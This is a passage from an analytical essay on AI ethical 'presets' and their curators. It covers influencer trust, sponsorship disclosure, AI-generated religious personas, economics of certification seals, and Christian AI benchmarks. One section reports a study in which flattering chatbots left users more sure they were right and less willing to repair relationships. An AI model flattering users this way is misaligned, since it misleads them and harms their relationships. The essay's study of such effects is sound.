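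### Following someone who doesn't know you

Influencers are likely curators because they can already reach a large online audience. Followers often feel that they know the influencer. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl named this one-sided closeness "para-social" in 1956, when they described television hosts who spoke to viewers as if to friends. Shaaba Lotun and colleagues reported in 2024 that people considered a YouTuber they felt close to better at meeting their emotional needs than a casual acquaintance, though not as good as a close friend.

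Such closeness can make moral advice more persuasive. In one of Wolff's studies, people were more likely to take advice from a human adviser they saw as similar to themselves. Some influencers work at being relatable. Religion Watch's *Muslim social media influencers intensifying religious individualism in Islamic societies?* summarises research by Bouziane Zaid and colleagues on four well-known figures in the Gulf. These influencers first entertain their followers with a story they recognise from their own lives, then deliver the moral lesson. This isn't dishonest, and preachers have done it for centuries.

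A follower's trust in an influencer may have some basis. Someone who has watched a woman raise three children on video for six years has seen how she treats people, which is more than most readers know about the ethicists they admire. But she chose what to film, and she doesn't know the follower, so she can't notice as a friend would when her general advice doesn't suit him.

People often judge sources by popularity instead of credentials. In a UNESCO survey of 500 online content creators in 45 countries, about 4 in 10 said that likes and views were a main sign of whether a source was credible. In a 2006 study, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts divided more than 14,000 visitors to a music site into separate groups. When the site displayed how often others had downloaded each song, the hits became bigger, and different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely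 did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise success depended heavily on luck. A preset that leads a marketplace's rankings may likewise rank highly because of an early burst of downloads. Follower counts are even weaker evidence of quality, since people follow accounts for jokes and recipes, and anyone can buy fake followers.

### When the curator is paid

According to Worldcrunch's *Minaret to mic drops*, Muslim influencers earn money from brand deals, product lines and paid subscriptions. Other influencers do the same. An influencer who recommends a preset might have a financial interest in the preset or in something it leads the AI to recommend, and the usual remedy is to disclose that interest.

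In many countries, the law requires influencers to disclose payment, but they often don't. European consumer authorities reported in 2024 that 97 percent of the 576 influencers they checked posted commercial content, but only 20 percent systematically disclosed it. Disclosure has some effect when people notice it. A 2020 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and colleagues found that it helps people recognise advertising and makes them think somewhat less of the brand and the person promoting it.

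Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make the advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers examine jars of coins up close and suggest values to listeners who saw the jars only briefly from a distance. Advisers who were paid more when listeners guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when listeners guessed high suggested about $20, and when they had to disclose this interest, they suggested about $24. Perhaps they felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate, or expected the listeners to discount what they said. The listeners did discount it, but not enough. Their guesses averaged about $14, $17 and $18 in the three conditions.

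The experiment used coins and strangers, and a curator who cares about her reputation may behave better. Still, a line such as "I have a partnership with this company" shouldn't reassure a user much. It also needs to appear where the user will see it at the right time. ASIS International describes a TikTok account called Guided in Grace, which has more than 10,000 followers and shows fictional pastors preaching. Its profile mentions that it uses AI, but its video captions don't, so someone who comes across a video in a feed sees no warning. If a vegan influencer's preset favours a sponsor's oat milk, a note on her profile similarly won't warn a user whose assistant is about to order it. The assistant should mention the sponsorship when it proposes the purchase.

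### Monks, rabbis and a pastor

Some religious influencers are AI-generated. Anis (2026), in *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI — and millions are listening*, describes Yang Mun, a Buddhist monk character with more than 2.5 million Instagram followers. The character speaks gently about forgiveness and anxiety, and the accounts sell books and a guided healing programme. Columbia News Service's *Millions found comfort in a Buddhist monk but he was never real* (2026) reports that users thank him for making them feel much better. The Federal describes a woman who signed up for something he offered and learned from a friend the next morning that he was AI-generated.

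The comfort may be real, since a kind sentence can help no matter who wrote it. But followers trust a monk partly because they assume he trained for decades, learned from other monks and lives by what he says. Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, looked through the account for Anis's report, which America Magazine carried. She couldn't find where it told followers that the monk was artificial. She also found a video in which he recommended coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for back pain, advice she said wasn't Buddhist at all.

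"Rabbi Goldman", who had a long grey beard and a black hat, reached more than 1.5 million followers before Instagram removed him. His videos promised to reveal what Jews know about money and led viewers to a $9 guide on investing like them. Mois Navon, a real Orthodox rabbi, called the character "a deep fake for antisemitism". An anonymous account making the same claims without the rabbi's costume would have had much less authority.

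An adviser's manner can also affect trust. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* reports that participants tended to trust a warm chatbot more when little was at stake. In serious cases, they saw more moral agency in one that seemed competent. A gentle old monk suits small worries, and a follower who comes to trust him about those may then ask him about larger ones.

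Other AI teachers are based on real people. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) describes gurus joining the chatbot trend. Shaykh AI draws on the approved teachings of Nurjan Mirahmadi, a Sufi teacher in Vancouver, and tells users that it is neither human nor a spiritual authority. Researchers at the University of Texas trained a system on more than 1,000 hours of lectures by Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk in New York. He tried it and thought it performed very well. It could cite the video and the minute in which he had said something, so a student could check its answer against his words. But he doubted that it could be a guru, because a guru is supposed to have lived the teaching.

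Justin Lester, pastor of Friendship Missionary Baptist Church in Vallejo, California, has built an AI version of himself that answers church members when he is unavailable. Christianity Daily's *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself* quotes him as saying that he gave it his YouTube, TikTok and Instagram accounts, his books and every sermon he has preached, and that it evolves every day.

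Of all these curators, Lester probably has the strongest case. He knows things about his congregation that a distant ethicist couldn't, such as which families have just lost someone and what people are likely to misunderstand. They know him too, and can compare the machine's answer with what he says on Sunday. If it tells a widow something cruel, she can complain to him in person, and he will still have to see her every week. Baptist congregations also generally choose their own pastors and can dismiss them. All this gives him strong reasons to correct mistakes, though it doesn't prove that his moral judgment is good.

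His method has weaknesses. A pastor who has preached for many years has probably changed his mind about something, and an archive of every sermon contains both views. The system may give a joke on TikTok as much weight as a chapter he revised five times. If the system really changes every day, nobody can have reviewed the version a member consults. He could reduce these problems by marking the sermons he no longer agrees with and, with the members' permission, regularly reading a sample of answers.

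An influencer with two million followers also answers to an audience, but in a much weaker sense. Followers can leave, which costs the influencer money, but they rarely know one another or learn how the advice affected anyone else. An influencer who fears losing them has a reason to be careful, but also to avoid ever telling them anything unwelcome.

### Choosing a chatbot because it agrees

Dennis Petri, director of the International Institute for Religious Freedom, declined a recent invitation to help train a chatbot to give conservative answers, and he explains why in Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*. He accepts that conservatives may reasonably find mainstream models biased, but he thinks a worldview that anyone can install with a prompt is only a costume. He also worries that people will choose machines that tell them what they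 already believe, when he wants help finding out when he is wrong.

Some evidence supports his worry. In Myers and Everett's first study, whether participants agreed with the advice predicted their trust far better than whether it came from a human. A 2009 meta-analysis of decades of experiments, by William Hart and colleagues, found that people moderately prefer information that supports their existing views. A user who tries several presets and keeps the one that seems wisest may therefore just be keeping the one that agrees with him. As the earlier example of the flatterer showed, that can be a poor way to find good judgment.

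A chatbot's agreement can also change how people treat each other. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A curator who let users' ratings guide every revision would probably end up with a flattering preset, even without intending to.

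In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), Giubilini and Savulescu argue that an adviser should work from the user's own principles. They think this would respect and even strengthen the user's autonomy, and help him reconcile his principles with his judgments about particular cases. On this view, a conservative who wants conservative answers is no more suspicious than a Catholic who reads Catholic books.

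The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a preset can be based on a user's principles and still produce advice that contradicts his conclusions. For example, a vegan using a vegan preset should expect the AI to tell her that her favourite wine was clarified with fish bladder. With a good conservative preset, the AI might tell a user who admires loyalty that he ought to phone his difficult brother. Petri's criticism is strongest against presets that supply one side's opinions on current controversies, since such opinions seldom require anything of the user.

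Krügel and colleagues suggest asking a chatbot for arguments on the other side. A user facing an important decision could also ask the preset of a curator he usually disagrees with. He should decide beforehand that he is looking for objections, because otherwise he may adopt whichever answer is more convenient.

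## When a seal of approval carries information

A user who can't judge a curator may be able to rely on a certifier, a third party that examines a preset or its curator and vouches for it, usually by letting the curator display a seal. Economists have studied seals on many goods whose quality buyers can't see. Some of those seals are very informative, but at least one was worse than no seal.

### Why careful curators need a seal

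Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained why good used cars are hard to sell for what they are worth. The seller knows whether his car is a lemon but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars fetch the same price. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on offer falls. In Akerlof's model, buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at any price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. If quality is evenly spread, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. Nobody will pay p for that, so no cars are sold.

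Something similar could happen to presets. Suppose users would pay $30 a year for a sound preset and $5 for an unsound one. A careful curator spends $20 per user on testing and revision, while a careless one spends nothing. If half of all presets are sound and users can't tell which, they will pay at most the average, $17.50. Careful curators then lose money and leave the market, and only the $5 presets remain. A seal that users trusted would let careful curators charge $30, leaving up to $10 per user to pay the certifier.

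Someone who follows a preset's advice about his dying mother may never learn whether it was right, whereas car buyers find out within a few months what they bought. Curators of bad presets may therefore not get the reputation they deserve.

### When bad sellers don't copy the signal

A seal helps only if bad sellers can't easily get it. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how this might work with education. Even if a degree teaches nothing useful, employers can use it to judge ability if able students find it so much easier to earn that the higher salary justifies the effort only for them.

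Suppose a seal is worth $10,000 a year to any curator, and a certifier charges $3,000 for an examination that passes 95 percent of sound presets and 10 percent of unsound ones. A curator with a sound preset can expect $9,500 from applying, before the fee. A curator who knows his preset is unsound can expect only $1,000, which is less than the fee, so he doesn't apply. If the certifier refunded the fee to those who failed, that curator would lose nothing by applying. Lytton (2014), in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, notes that Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for fire safety, charged as much for a failed test as for a passed one. The policy removed a reason to pass bad products, and it probably also discouraged applicants who expected to fail.

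This mechanism depends on sellers knowing how good their products are. A dishonest curator may know that her preset is bad and be deterred by the fee. But the fee won't deter a sincere curator who is confident in her mistaken views, so the examination has to screen out her preset.

### What a seal is worth

Suppose there are 1,000 presets, half of them sound, and every curator applies for a seal.

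| Examination | Sound presets with a seal | Unsound presets with a seal | Chance that a sealed preset is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 95% of sound and 10% of unsound presets | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| Passes 95% of sound and 60% of unsound presets | 475 | 300 | 61% |
| Five certifiers of the first kind, and curators show only a success | 500 | 205 | 71% |

The lax certifier's seal is nearly worthless, since a user who picked at random would have a 50 percent chance of getting a sound preset anyway. Submitting a preset to one strict certifier after another until one approves it weakens the seal almost as much, even though no certifier has lowered its standards. If the certifiers' errors are unrelated, an unsound preset with a 90 percent chance of failing each examination has only a 59 percent chance of failing all five (0.9⁵ = 0.59), which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one certifier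 would approve it.

Publishing failed examinations would largely solve this. A user who saw that a preset had passed one examination and failed four would know it was almost certainly unsound. A marketplace could also name two certifiers in advance and require a pass from both, which would make a sealed preset 99 percent likely to be sound.

Even a strict certifier's seal gives less assurance when sound presets are rare. If 10 percent of presets were sound, a preset with the first certifier's seal would have a 51 percent chance of being sound.

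A seal's value also depends on who applies for it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sellers are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Suppose that 20 percent of curators with sound presets apply to the lax certifier, compared with 40 percent of those with unsound presets, who have more need to reassure users. Then 95 sound presets and 120 unsound ones get the seal. A preset with the seal is only 44 percent likely to be sound, and users would do better to choose one without it.

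### What certifiers want

The analysis so far assumes a certifier with fixed error rates, but certifiers also choose how much to reveal. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

Suppose presets are worth anything from $0 to $100 to users, spread evenly, and each curator knows what their own is worth. If the only certifier charges $50 to publish a preset's exact value, only curators in the top half will pay, so it earns an average of $25 per curator. No other single fee earns more. But it could give an identical certificate to everyone who pays. If users assume any preset without one is worthless, every curator has to buy it. Certified presets then sell for the average value, $50, and the certifier can charge every curator just under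 that amount. It earns nearly twice as much, and users learn nothing about which presets are better.

This result depends on the certifier charging the same price for every certificate. In *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017), a certifier that can set a different price for each grade earns most by revealing everything. But other models also predict limited disclosure. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024), where a product's quality can also affect how much the seller values keeping it, the most profitable scheme leaves some sellers uninformed about their own products. A buyer who sees no certificate then can't tell whether the product is bad or nobody examined it.

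Stahl and Strausz argue that having buyers pay for certification, often the first improvement people suggest, can backfire. When sellers pay, the good ones seek certificates, so even the absence of a certificate is informative. When buyers pay, a certifier earns most if buyers are unsure about quality, which gives it a reason to keep them unsure. But Stahl and Strausz assume that certifiers report honestly, and they deliberately leave out bribery and leniency, the main worries about certifiers paid by sellers.

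Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, but Lytton warns that it can also lead them to lower their standards to win clients. An auditing firm rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before the company's products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on whether buyers can tell a strict certifier from a lax one.

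### TRUSTe and the websites it certified

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal to websites, including those of Microsoft and eBay. Edelman measured how informative the seal was using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to check for spyware.

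Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4 percent of those with TRUSTe's seal failed these tests (50 of 924), compared with 2.5 percent of those without it. Certified sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites that offer downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. One certified site promised free gifts, and an email address given to it received 485 messages a week.

Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's rules also didn't restrict spyware or the number of emails a site could send, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking them. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, replying that 12 percent of applicants weren't certified and that all the others had to make changes first. But a rejection rate doesn't show whether the right applicants were rejected. And as Edelman points out, users seemed to take the seal as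 a general sign of good business practice, whatever the rules covered.

TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices and charged the sites up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward, and none led it to require a change at any site. Its terms forbade users to rely on its certifications.

Edelman suggests that some users are slow to learn to stop trusting such a seal, so reputable early members lend credibility to later ones. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 had a bad rating when he checked, but 3.4 percent of those certified in January 2006 did.

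A rival, BBBOnLine's privacy seal, seems to have been better. Only 3 of its 287 sites failed, though that is too few to show that they were safer than uncertified sites. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, which made it slow. It later closed the programme to new applicants, while the less careful certifier stayed in the market.

The FTC (2015), the American consumer protection agency, approved a settlement of its complaint that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013 and had misrepresented itself as a nonprofit.

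### How kosher certification became reliable

Kosher claims in America were unreliable at first. According to Lytton, New York City's markets department estimated in 1925 that 40 percent of the meat sold there as kosher wasn't, and industry and consumer groups thought the figure was higher. Butchers could charge more for kosher meat, and customers couldn't tell the difference by looking.

Packaged food changed the economics of kosher certification, because one inspection could cover tens of thousands of jars. Alexander Rosenberg, a rabbi who took over the Orthodox Union's certification service in 1950, also changed how inspectors were paid. Until then, food companies had often hired local rabbis, who needed the money to supplement small congregational salaries. The Orthodox Union instead charged companies centrally and paid its rabbis fixed salaries, whether or not a product passed. Companies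 still funded the system, but the inspector's income no longer depended on pleasing them.

The Orthodox Union now certifies about half a million products a year. Its legal department investigates around 500 questionable uses of its symbol and takes action in about 50. New York State's inspectors found only 4 violations of the kosher fraud law in more than 3,700 inspections of food plants between 2005 and 2010. These figures suggest that companies mostly follow the standards the certifiers apply, though the first set comes from the certifier itself. They don't show whether those standards are right, since rabbis disagree about what counts as kosher.

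Lytton attributes this reliability partly to a shared religious mission and partly to the market. Food companies gain sales from certification, and certifiers compete to be known as strict. The agencies also check each other's work, because if one approves vanilla extract that isn't kosher, the mistake affects every ice cream made with it, including ice cream certified by other agencies. Five large agencies control more than 80 percent of the American market, which makes it easier to agree on standards.

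Customers may matter most in keeping a seal reliable. Lytton explains in a Cato Institute article that only 8 percent of people who buy food because it is kosher are religious Jews, but those who eat only kosher food read ingredient lists, phone the certifying agencies about suspicious labels and pass on warnings. The other 92 percent benefit from this without doing anything. The agencies also publish their own mistakes, and the largest do so several times a month.

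### Sharia boards in Islamic finance

Islamic law forbids interest, so a bank that wants to sell an Islamic mortgage or bond has a board of scholars confirm that the product complies. Customers look for names they trust. Asiamoney's *The Shariah scholar cartel* (2006) reported that about a dozen people sat on the boards of nearly every international institution in the business, because few scholars had the necessary mix of skills. The National's *Scholars juggle faith, commerce as Sharia finance grows* counts 46 boards for Nizam Yaquby of Bahrain and 45 for another scholar. MEED credits Yaquby with more than 70 corporate positions. A scholar who worked 250 days a year and did nothing else could give each of 46 boards about five and a half days, and some contracts run to reams of paper.

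Banks pay the scholars who review their products, and The Express Tribune describes the rewards as substantial. GlobalCapital's *Scholars in demand* reports that several top banks shared scholars, often the same group. A customer who sees the boards of two rival banks approve the same kind of bond may therefore be counting one opinion twice, as with the five ethicists who trained under one teacher.

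A scholar who sits on many boards may be more independent of any one bank. If he sits on 46 boards that pay equally, losing one costs him about 2 percent of his board income, whereas a scholar with one client could lose all of it. But condemning a product that all 46 banks sell would still be expensive for him.

Muhammad Taqi Usmani, who chaired the board of scholars at AAOIFI, an Islamic finance standards body, declared that about 85 percent of Islamic bonds were un-Islamic. Bankers said that sales then fell sharply. His ruling shows that a leading scholar could act against the industry's interests. It also implies that, by his standards, other scholars had been approving forbidden products for years.

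AAOIFI later drafted rules on scholars' shareholdings and on how many boards they could join. Reuters reported that Yaquby and another leading scholar objected. Khorshid (2012), in *Adding social responsibility and accountability to the mandate of Sharia advisory boards*, wrote that advisers were still rarely held accountable or closely supervised. Much of this reporting is more than ten years old, and although it shows that scholars had conflicts of interest, it doesn't show that they approved products they believed were forbidden.

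*A canary in a Coalmine!* (Virk, Nawaz and Molyneux), a study of Islamic banks in the Gulf, found that banks did better financially when their boards had a high proportion of prominent scholars, but worse when a prominent scholar chaired the board. The finding concerns financial performance, not compliance with Islamic law. It fits the idea that famous names help sell products, which is also why a marketplace might want famous ethicists to endorse its presets.

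### Whether presets are more like kosher food or Islamic bonds

A vegan preset for shopping has a good chance of working like kosher certification. Strict vegans already read labels, and one who finds gelatine in her delivery can complain and warn others. Like the observant Jews who phone the kosher agencies, she would protect users who never check.

Most users of a general ethical preset can't judge its quality themselves. If it gives a man bad advice about his mother, he may not recognise it as bad. Nobody else is likely to see the advice, because the conversation is private, whereas every shopper sees the same label on a jar. These users are more like bank customers who look for a familiar name because they can't assess a bond contract.

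Preset curators could come to depend on one another in the way that makes kosher agencies check each other's work. When one curator builds on another's constitution, a mistake in the original spreads to the copy, much as non-kosher vanilla makes ice cream non-kosher. But kosher agencies check because they lose customers over mistakes. A curator who copies a faulty clause may face no consequences unless certifiers trace the mistake and publish it.

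Certifiers could copy the kosher agencies' pay arrangements now. Curators would pay a central office, which would pay reviewers the same whatever they decided. The office would also have to assign the reviewers, since a curator who could choose among them would probably pick the most lenient.

### Four things a seal could vouch for

A seal on a preset could certify the curator's qualifications, the text's faithfulness to a tradition, the model's behaviour or the moral soundness of its advice. Users may not notice which of these it covers, and a certifier that checks only one may benefit from letting them assume it checked all four.

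A curator's qualifications are the easiest thing to certify. The HEC-C examination for hospital ethics consultants, for example, tests knowledge of accepted norms. But a well-qualified curator can still write a careless preset.

Scholars check whether a preset is faithful to a tradition by comparing its text with the tradition's sources, as a Catholic censor does with a book before a bishop grants an imprimatur. An altered copy of the preset would need a new approval, as a new edition of an approved book does.

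Certifying behaviour requires testing a particular preset on a particular model, and testing it again when either changes. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) grades models without presets. Its preliminary results cover 17 models, and its criteria include support for human rights and democracy. EuroSafeAI aims to test all frontier models instead of waiting for applicants, so it avoids the selection problem that hurt TRUSTe. But readers can't tell from its grades what a model will do with a curator's instructions loaded. The tester's own interests matter too. Gloo, for instance, sells AI products to churches and also publishes a benchmark of Christian values.

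Many users want moral soundness most, but the arithmetic in the seal example doesn't work for it. The 90 percent figure depends on someone having measured that the certifier passes only 10 percent of unsound presets. Edelman could measure the equivalent for TRUSTe because SiteAdvisor had independently identified which sites sent spam. No comparable test can identify which moral advice is wrong, so a certifier that claims to vouch for moral soundness is reporting its own moral opinion, which may be worth having but has no measurable error rate.

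### An AI certificate from TRUSTe's successor

TRUSTe became TrustArc in 2017, according to the Global CBPR Forum (2024), but still puts its old name on its seals. It now offers a seal for AI. MediaNews4U reports that the AI seal launched in March 2024 and that an advertising technology company was among the first to earn it.

TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification* covers how an organisation governs data and AI. Its seven pillars include safety, fairness and reliability, but it addresses a model's behaviour only indirectly, through the organisation's practices. It doesn't assess a curator's qualifications, whether a preset's text matches the tradition it represents, or whether moral advice is sound. A company could therefore earn the seal and still publish a preset that gets vegan ethics wrong.

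The organisation that wants the seal is still the customer, as it was when Edelman wrote. TrustArc's *TRUSTe Data Privacy Certification Standards* requires participants in the AI programme to follow the company's general governance rules. Under TrustArc's *Assurance Program Governance Standards* (2023), which predates the AI programme, TrustArc bases its decision on supporting evidence and a questionnaire that the participant completes. It may also order audits at the participant's expense, and it randomly checks websites that display the seal.

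TrustArc reviews each participant every year and withdraws the certificate of any that hasn't corrected its problems by the anniversary of its last certification. It may also withdraw a certificate immediately, after giving notice, for a serious breach such as deceptive trade practices or refusing to cooperate with an investigation. It can restore the certificate once it has verified that the problems are fixed. These rules are sensible, but the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised annual reviews and skipped many of them. Users would have better grounds for trusting the seal if TrustArc published how many organisations apply for it, are refused it and lose it each year.

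TrustArc's rule that participants may not host its seal themselves would be particularly useful for presets. TrustArc serves the seal from its own computers, so it can remove the seal from a website when a certificate ends. A downloaded preset would keep its seal even after the certifier withdrew its approval, unless the assistant checked that the seal was still valid. The assistant could check with the certifier each time it loads the preset and warn the user if the seal is no longer valid.

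## Testing whether a preset does what its curator says

The most direct way to test a preset is to compare the model's answers with the curator's verdicts on cases that the preset's text doesn't mention, but published tests rarely do this. The superego system's harm tests loaded only the universal floor, and the best-known religious benchmarks load no preset. Many tests also rely on a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written standard.

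### How Gloo's Christian benchmark works

Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, describe how the technology company Gloo runs its Christian benchmark:

1. The tester puts 807 questions to a model, one at a time, with no follow-up. About 43 percent have fixed correct answers. The rest are open-ended, such as how to forgive a close friend.
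2. Each question belongs to one of seven dimensions of a good life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances or faith.
3. Each dimension has a model judge, which plays an expert in that field. The judge decides whether an open-ended answer is relevant to its dimension and, if so, scores it against a weighted list of criteria.
4. Every dimension gets three scores from 0 to 100. They cover factual accuracy, the open-ended answers to its own questions, and answers to other dimensions' questions that touch on it. Advice about debt that mentions marriage, for example, can count towards relationships.
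5. The geometric mean of the three scores is the model's score for that dimension, and the geometric mean of the seven dimensions is its overall score.

Gloo also runs a general version with the same questions but different grading. In the Christian version, each judge plays a Christian expert and applies criteria based on beliefs that the main Christian traditions share.

A geometric mean multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, which penalises uneven results. A model that scores 80 in six dimensions and 20 in faith has an ordinary average of 71 and a geometric mean of 66. That is still a respectable score despite the terrible result on faith, although Skytland and colleagues write that strength in one dimension can't make up for weakness in another.

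The question about forgiving a friend shows what the Christian criteria reward. In one sample answer, the model recommends forgiveness because it helps the person who forgives, and suggests journaling and therapy. That answer scores well on the general version and badly on the Christian one, because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping. An answer that scores better cites Ephesians, separates forgiveness from reconciliation, and suggests prayer and perhaps talking to a pastor.

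### What the scores did between December and June

In December 2025, the 20 models that Gloo tested averaged 78 on the general version and 61 on the Christian one. Every model scored lower on the Christian version, by 10 to 22 points. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives the results for 36 models in June 2026. The table shows the average scores by dimension.

| Dimension | General, Dec | Christian, Dec | Fall | General, June | Christian, June | Fall |
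|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 79 | 48 | 31 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 | 21 | 82 | 66 | 16 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 | 19 | 74 | 59 | 15 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 | 16 | 84 | 72 | 12 |
| Relationships | 84 | 73 | 11 | 84 | 75 | 9 |
| Character | 66 | 56 | 10 | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| Health | 80 | 75 | 5 | 81 | 75 | 6 |

The highest Christian score in June was 78, which GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 shared. Each had fallen only 4 points from its general score. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell furthest, by 19. (Scores like these get garbled in retelling. Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* reported that Claude had done best on the Christian version in December, but in Gloo's table the Claude models scored 60 to 63 and Alibaba's Qwen3 led with 70.)

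The gap between the two versions narrowed, but Gloo warns against reading this as progress. It thinks the most likely cause is that it tested different models, and it can't rule out a change in the judges.

Something other than the models seems to have changed too. OpenAI has published the parameters of GPT OSS 120B, so nobody can quietly update that model. But several of its answers on faith scored 0 in December and in the 70s or 80s in June. The faith judge also rated 39 percent of its answers to other dimensions' questions as relevant, up from 24 percent. Gloo says the model's answers were warmer and more spiritual, but that it doesn't know why the judge rated more of them as relevant. The cause could be chance variation in the answers, different settings at the company hosting the model, or a change in the judge. The model's overall Christian score rose by only 2 points, so averages seem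 much steadier than scores for single answers.

Some averages moved a lot too. Skytland and colleagues list GPT-5.2 at 66 in December, but the June report lists it at 78, as a new entry. GPT-5.1's accuracy on factual questions about character dropped from 87 to 38 percent. Those questions have an answer key, so a judge's taste can't explain the drop, and a scoring fault seems more likely than a real loss of knowledge.

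### Whether the default is secular

Skytland and colleagues conclude that models aren't neutral. They say models default to "Procedural Secularism", avoiding religious claims, putting individual autonomy first, and relying on the language of therapy and consensus.

The 17-point fall can't establish this. The Christian criteria reward things that the general criteria don't require, so almost any answer written without them in mind will lose points, including a neutral one. It would help to grade the same answers by other standards, such as a Muslim one that rewards reliance on the Quran and a humanist one that rewards saying that people must find meaning without God. If the models lost about 17 points on both, it would be fairer to say that they avoid taking sides. If they lost points only on the Muslim standard, "secular" would be a good description. Skytland and colleagues suggest benchmarks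 for other traditions as future work.

The sample answers are better evidence than the averages. If a model recommends forgiveness because it helps the forgiver heal, the reason is self-interested, and plenty of people think it is the wrong one. Nick Skytland made a similar point to Axios about financial advice, which he said models mostly aim at saving or earning more, whereas many churches also teach generosity. These defaults contain a view of what forgiveness and money are for, so Gloo seems right that they aren't neutral, but many secular people would object to the same answers.

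Researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities tested 27 models with 150 questions on topics such as grief, marriage and addiction, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026). They also surveyed 1,125 American adults about whether they expected religion to appear in answers to personal and ethical questions. They argue that a model should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. By contrast, Gloo's benchmark marked down an answer about becoming productive again for leaving out themes such as confession and vocation, though the question didn't mention religion.

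The same project may also complicate calling the models "secular". The news aggregator Particle.news' summary, *New Benchmark Finds Popular AI Models Tilt Toward Catholicism*, reports that the models responded favourably to Catholicism when asked about conversion, and less favourably to atheism and agnosticism. If the summary is accurate, a model can leave God out of advice about money and still favour a church when somebody asks about joining one.

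The larger problem for someone choosing a preset is that Gloo tested models without telling them the user was Christian. A low score shows why a Christian might want a preset, but not whether any preset works.

### A company that writes the test and sells the remedy

Gloo has a commercial interest in these results. Quartz reports that the company is building a chatbot called Faith Assistant and a model called Kallm, which is based on DeepSeek. In Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025), the company's own models scored between 72 and 85 on faith, while no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above 60. Gloo reports that its models lead by 30 points or more on the Christian benchmark as a whole.

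The advantage may well be real, since a model trained on Christian material should do better by Christian criteria. But before buying, a church needs to know how Gloo's model compares with an ordinary model given a one-line instruction to answer from a Christian perspective, which the church could add for free. Skytland and colleagues say it is an open question how much such an instruction would raise the scores. Until somebody measures that, a buyer can't tell whether Gloo's training adds anything beyond the instruction.

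Gloo does have safeguards. Specialists in theology, psychology and ethics reviewed the questions, and Gloo then cut the set from 1,229 to 807 and made more of them open-ended. It compared two judges on a subset of questions, and the judges ranked the models consistently. It says nobody should use the benchmark to certify theological correctness or replace a pastor's judgment. In June it tested every model without Gloo's own additions, so that the rankings wouldn't promote them.

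The two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are a large and a small model from the same company and may share biases, so their agreement is limited evidence that the scoring is accurate. Both date from 2024 and are much less capable than many of the models they grade. The human specialists reviewed the questions, but Skytland and colleagues leave it to later work to have theologians and pastors check the scoring.

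Gloo also keeps the full question set and the raw answers private, though qualified researchers may request a package with redacted questions. Secrecy is reasonable because developers could train their models on published questions. But Gloo is also a developer, and outsiders can't rule out that it trained on the questions, though nothing suggests it did. An independent body could solve this by writing new questions and testing Gloo's models and everyone else's on them.

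### Seven questions and seven scholars

The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, used human graders instead. Graham's *AI Christian Benchmark*, which it published in 2025, tested seven AI services on seven questions that people often type into Google, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Is the Bible reliable?" Seven Christian scholars edited the marking criteria and graded the answers. DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity scored highest, with 64 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (61), GPT-4o (59), Grok 4 (52), Claude 4 Sonnet (50) and Llama 3.7 (40).

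A score of 65 is supposed to mean that an answer broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that most churches accept. A score of 80 is supposed to mean that it reflects the Gospel Coalition's founding documents and historic Protestant confessions. An answer that a Catholic finds excellent could therefore score below 80. The overall scores are also hard to reconcile with the commentary. The top two services both averaged just under 65, but according to the commentary they broadly agreed with the creed.

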